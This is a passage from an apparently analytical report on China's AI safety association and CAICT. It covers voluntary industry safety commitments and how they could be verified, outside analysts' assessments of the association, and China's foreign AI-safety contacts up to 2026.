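A list of common practices can help a company set up its first safety team, but it is much less useful for finding out whether Alibaba, for example, red-teamed its latest model before release. To show that, Alibaba would have to name the model, describe the tests and report what it changed as a result. Yu's remark at Boao suggests that more companies may have disclosed information by March 2026, but the report of the speech doesn't include details of what they disclosed.

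CAICT has the means to verify the pledges. Its 2025 test of coding models covered three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and is relevant to the second commitment, on testing models before release. But Concordia AI does not describe the test as a check on the pledges, and most of the results are anonymous, so the public can't use them to hold a particular company to its promise.

It is also unclear whether CAICT's 2026 safety evaluations verify the commitments. ChinAI's account of the programme mentions no link to them, and two of the companies that passed, Unisound and Shumei, are not among the 22 signatories. To verify the commitments with its existing tests, CAICT could test every signatory against a particular commitment and publish the results by name.

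### The case for self-regulation

CAICT mainly argues that safety and growth support each other. The 2025 Framework presents self-regulation as a way to earn public trust and to use a high level of safety to support "high-quality development". In the foreword to its January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT adds that AI risks are more varied and harder to test for than older cybersecurity risks, and that traditional management methods do not fit them well. It concludes that companies need a common plan of action while the technology is still changing.

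This argument has some merit, since a regulator that wrote detailed testing rules in 2024 would have had to keep rewriting them. The pledges also go further than the law in places. ChinAI cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, about how Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. A company that follows the second commitment and red-teams every model before release is therefore doing more than the law requires.

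The 2025 Framework contains no penalties, deadlines or independent audits, and no procedure for removing a company that breaks its pledges. Companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but outsiders can't oversee much when the disclosures are generic and the test results are anonymous.

The Seoul commitments are also voluntary. In 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance worldwide as patchy and reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Even so, breaches of specific promises are easier to identify. If a company publishes a threshold and then releases a model that exceeds it, critics can point to the breach. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to set a "realistic" baseline or to prevent misuse in an undefined field.

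Singer suggests taking the Chinese pledges more seriously than their wording implies, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely and a company may hesitate to ignore a pledge that MIIT's own think tank manages. Singer also traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to work in 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. If the 2025 Framework also leads to binding rules, companies that comply now will have a head start. But a regulator could hardly enforce the sixth commitment without first deciding which risks it covers.

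## How have outside analysts described the association and CAICT's place in it?

Most outside analysts describe the association as China's voice in international talks on AI safety, and CAICT as one of the members that do practical work of their own. They disagree about how much the association adds to that work. There are also fewer independent opinions than publications, because some publications share authors. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the 2024 IAPS report, and they wrote the June 2025 paper and its October follow-up in AI Frontiers with Scott Singer.

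### The search for a counterpart in 2024

In October 2024, before the association existed, IAPS tried to work out which Chinese bodies foreign AI safety institutes should talk to. The authors searched public sources for government-linked institutions that did similar work to the British and American institutes, and recommended five:

| Institution | Recommended for | Later in the association? |
|---|---|---|
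| CAICT | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260, a committee of China's national standards body | Standards | No |
| Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | Through Tsinghua University |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | Yes |

The case for CAICT rested on its Fangsheng testing platform and its leading role in AIIA, which IAPS thought probably gave it a lot of influence over Chinese AI companies. IAPS also cited a CAICT paper on large models that discussed sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. But it recommended CAICT only for evaluations and named three other bodies for international cooperation. This turned out to be fairly close to how the association works, with Tsinghua handling most of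 the communication with foreigners.

ChinaTalk reported that two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for an AI safety institute in July 2024 so that China could take part in the growing international network.

### First impressions in February 2025

In an analysis published five days before the Paris launch, DigiChina saw the association as an attempt to include China in international discussions. The official list of side events at the Paris summit described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, and called it effectively a consortium of existing institutions.

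DigiChina also looked for hints about who would run the association and found them only in the launch programme, which featured Yao, Xue Lan and CAICT's Wei Liang. DigiChina stressed that it was speculating, and little has emerged since then to suggest that Wei leads the association. Singer and colleagues profiled four notable people involved in building it, none of them from CAICT: Yao, Xue and Fu Ying from Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

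Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, was more sceptical. The newsletter acknowledged that the association included almost all of China's top AI research institutions, but questioned whether that mattered without an agenda, authority or resources. It expected the association mainly to represent China in dialogues. It said China's complicated AI regulation would determine whether the association ever tested models, as the British and American institutes did. It thought such testing unlikely in the short term, and that forecast has held up so far.

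### The Carnegie paper

The most thorough study is the June 2025 paper by Singer and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They concluded that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that it also served as a coalition for advising the government. They found few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing models.

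The British institute started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models and researches "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The association, by contrast, appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, which makes sense if its audience is foreign.

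Singer and colleagues name CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as three members that had already done substantial work on safety evaluations. The members' tests range from checking for outputs that could harm China's national image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues describe the quality and nature of these evaluations as "sometimes unclear". Their comment is about the three institutions together rather than CAICT specifically, though it fits CAICT's anonymised results well.

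The paper expects the association to matter mainly by giving its members and their experts more political weight, but examples involving CAICT are hard to find. It presents the 2024 Commitments as a success for the Chinese experts who care about AI safety, and leaves open whether CAICT and AIIA can use them to bring Chinese and foreign standards closer together. But AIIA published the Commitments two months before the association's launch, which makes them a weak example of its influence. The 2025 Framework is a better candidate, though its text changed only modestly.

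Singer and colleagues believe that several of the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and Yao, Xue and Zeng have all publicly expressed such worries for years. They think the government's support comes mostly from its wish to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority is economic growth. They infer this from the government's other policies, since no official has explained the decision.

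### Why China chose a network

Analysts agree that the association is a loose network but explain this differently. Geopolitechs suspected that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government either had not decided what to do or preferred to leave things as they were. Singer and colleagues think this looseness helped the government, because it could send representatives abroad without committing to one institution at home.

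The history of 2024 supports both explanations. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that already used a literal English translation of the association's Chinese name. He later led the Beijing institute, one of the rivals for the national role. The association left out the institute but included Zeng through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The government might well have arrived at this compromise because it wanted to avoid offending anyone or because it couldn't make up its mind.

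The China technology analyst Paul Triolo offered a third explanation in the summer of 2026, in his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report written with Graylin and other colleagues. He argues that the network is typical of how Beijing governs strategic technologies. Beijing also often relies on overlapping institutions that combine research, standards and industrial policy in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. Foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may therefore have been wrong to look for a single institution.

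Triolo's explanation has become more plausible with time. In July 2026, the association still described itself as a collaborative network of the same eight members. If the network had been a stopgap, it might have had a secretariat or a lead institution by then. Prolonged indecision could also explain the lack of change.

### Safety institute or diplomatic front?

The association arguably meets Singer and colleagues' broad definition of an AI safety institute, since it has government backing and claims some responsibility for reducing AI risks. It clearly fails a stricter definition, modelled on the British institute, that would require it to test advanced models itself.

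The association can be a network and still count as a safety institute. Canada, France and India also divided the job among existing organisations, and AI Frontiers compares the association's decentralised structure to those of the Canadian institute and France's INESIA. Canada and France were both among the initial members of the international network. In its stated concerns, the association is even closer to the original idea of a safety institute than some of these newer bodies. Singer and colleagues point out that neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025, whereas the association's founding document discusses catastrophic and existential risks.

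The comparison has limits, because institutes with similar structures may do different work. A network can divide testing among its members, pay for it and publish the results jointly, but there is no public sign that the association's members do this.

Singer and colleagues argue that the association could be useful as a "docking point" for international coordination, even if it adds no new capacity. Before 2025, a foreign institute had to choose among the five candidates on the IAPS list without knowing which the government would accept as a counterpart. Now it can approach a body with official support. Officials who hesitate to contact a Chinese ministry's think tank may also find it easier to attend an event run by academics.

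How useful this is depends on what happens after the first contact. If the British institute wanted to compare its cyber tests with CAICT's test of coding models, the association could introduce them, but CAICT would have to provide the test items, the models' names and the staff. The association has no known power to make CAICT do so, and the British institute could also write to CAICT directly. Singapore worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming without needing the association as an intermediary.

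The association is therefore best understood as a diplomatic platform for institutions that do their testing separately. Several members do serious technical work, so "diplomatic front" is too harsh if it implies otherwise. The term "safety institute" overstates the association's role if readers imagine the British one.

### The first test of its influence

Singer and colleagues proposed WAIC 2025 as an early test of the association's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety, and whether concrete commitments would follow.

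Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. The conference released a global action plan with 13 proposals, several of them on safety, without specifying which government bodies would carry them out. The number of forums on AI safety and governance rose from 15 to 16. Concordia AI considered the 2025 Framework the most concrete news from the association's session, and described it as CAICT continuing to promote its commitments with the association's backing.

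Three months after the Carnegie paper, a follow-up article by the same team in AI Frontiers said the association had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world. A Communist Party decision in July 2024 had called for an AI safety supervision system, and many observers took this as a hint that China would create an institute to test advanced models. The article said China had instead built something closer to a platform for engagement. It credited the association for its panels at WAIC, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents. Many in the audience were probably hearing such discussions for the first time.

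This was a fair way to test whether leaders cared about safety, but it gave little evidence about whether the association was the reason. The paper's most hopeful evidence has the same problem. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership. But according to Concordia AI, the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association.

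By 2026 China's leaders were showing more interest in AI safety. Xi Jinping gave his first keynote at WAIC that July and spoke about keeping AI safe and secure. One leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". There is no public evidence that the association caused this increased interest.

### Is CAICT a tester or a standards body?

Analysts writing in 2026 describe CAICT in two different ways. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, published that spring, calls it one of the country's most prominent government-backed safety testers. Graylin and colleagues barely mention it. Triolo groups CAICT with TC260 as a standards body, and lists both alongside the association among the organisations that took part in discussions at WAIC.

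Triolo sees a division of labour in which institutions in Shanghai build the technical tools for evaluating advanced models, while those in Beijing decide which risks to evaluate and why. His main example in Shanghai is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the most capable Chinese institution in this field because it trains large models itself. His Beijing examples are Tsinghua and Zeng's institute. CAICT doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is in Beijing but tests models.

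The two accounts are compatible. CAICT tests many Chinese models and products, but has published little on the frontier risks that interest Triolo. Concordia AI reports that CAICT released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark on 10 February 2026, adding deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. Until it does, the Shanghai laboratory has a stronger claim than CAICT to be China's tester of frontier risks.

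Neither the Shanghai laboratory nor CAICT has the authority of a national evaluator. Triolo notes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, and that it would be judging its own competitors. CAICT has its own conflict of interest through AIIA.

CAICT's role in standards is growing. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory as chair and CAICT's Wei Kai as one of four vice-chairs. At its first meeting, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The association's July workshop also discussed mutual recognition of standards, but the working group, unlike the association, can draft national standards. A foreign institute that wants comparable tests may therefore find it more useful to meet CAICT through TC260 than through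 the association.

CAICT and AIIA also kept launching projects in their own names. Concordia AI reports that 13 companies signed AIIA's commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026. When OpenClaw, an agent program, spread rapidly in China soon afterwards, AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests. CAICT researchers worked with two universities to disclose and fix a vulnerability in OpenClaw. Concordia AI does not mention the association in connection with any of these projects.

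Concordia AI is the closest observer of CAICT's safety work, but it is not a complete outsider, since it wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory and has organised workshops with Tsinghua.

### Foreign contacts since the launch

The association's known foreign contacts have mostly taken place at events. Its July 2026 workshop drew science officials from foreign embassies as well as the visiting delegation members, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Three of the workshop's four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. The attendance shows that foreigners are willing to talk to the association, but the published account contains no announcement of a joint test or agreement.

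American restrictions make technical work harder. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which stops American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers says the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but expects it to discourage researchers from such contact because the exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI.

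The association does not appear to have joined the international network that China was not part of in 2024. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the British science ministry (DSIT) announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new focus on measurement would suit CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory better than the association, which runs no tests.

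China has also created a much larger diplomatic body, a world AI cooperation organisation. When the government first proposed it, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that it would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Graylin and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, but no major Western democracy did. The organisation focuses on training and infrastructure for developing countries. The association held its workshop two days after the signing, with British and American participants, so for now the two bodies seem to serve different audiences.

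Direct talks between the United States and China could give the association a more important role. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the two governments had launched an AI dialogue. Neither the association nor CAICT appears to have a publicly named role in it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that neither country has a fully mature system for governing frontier AI, and that many agencies with overlapping responsibilities will be involved. The negotiators may eventually need technical bodies to agree on tests or definitions of incidents. CAICT would be an obvious candidate for that work, whether or not the association is involved.
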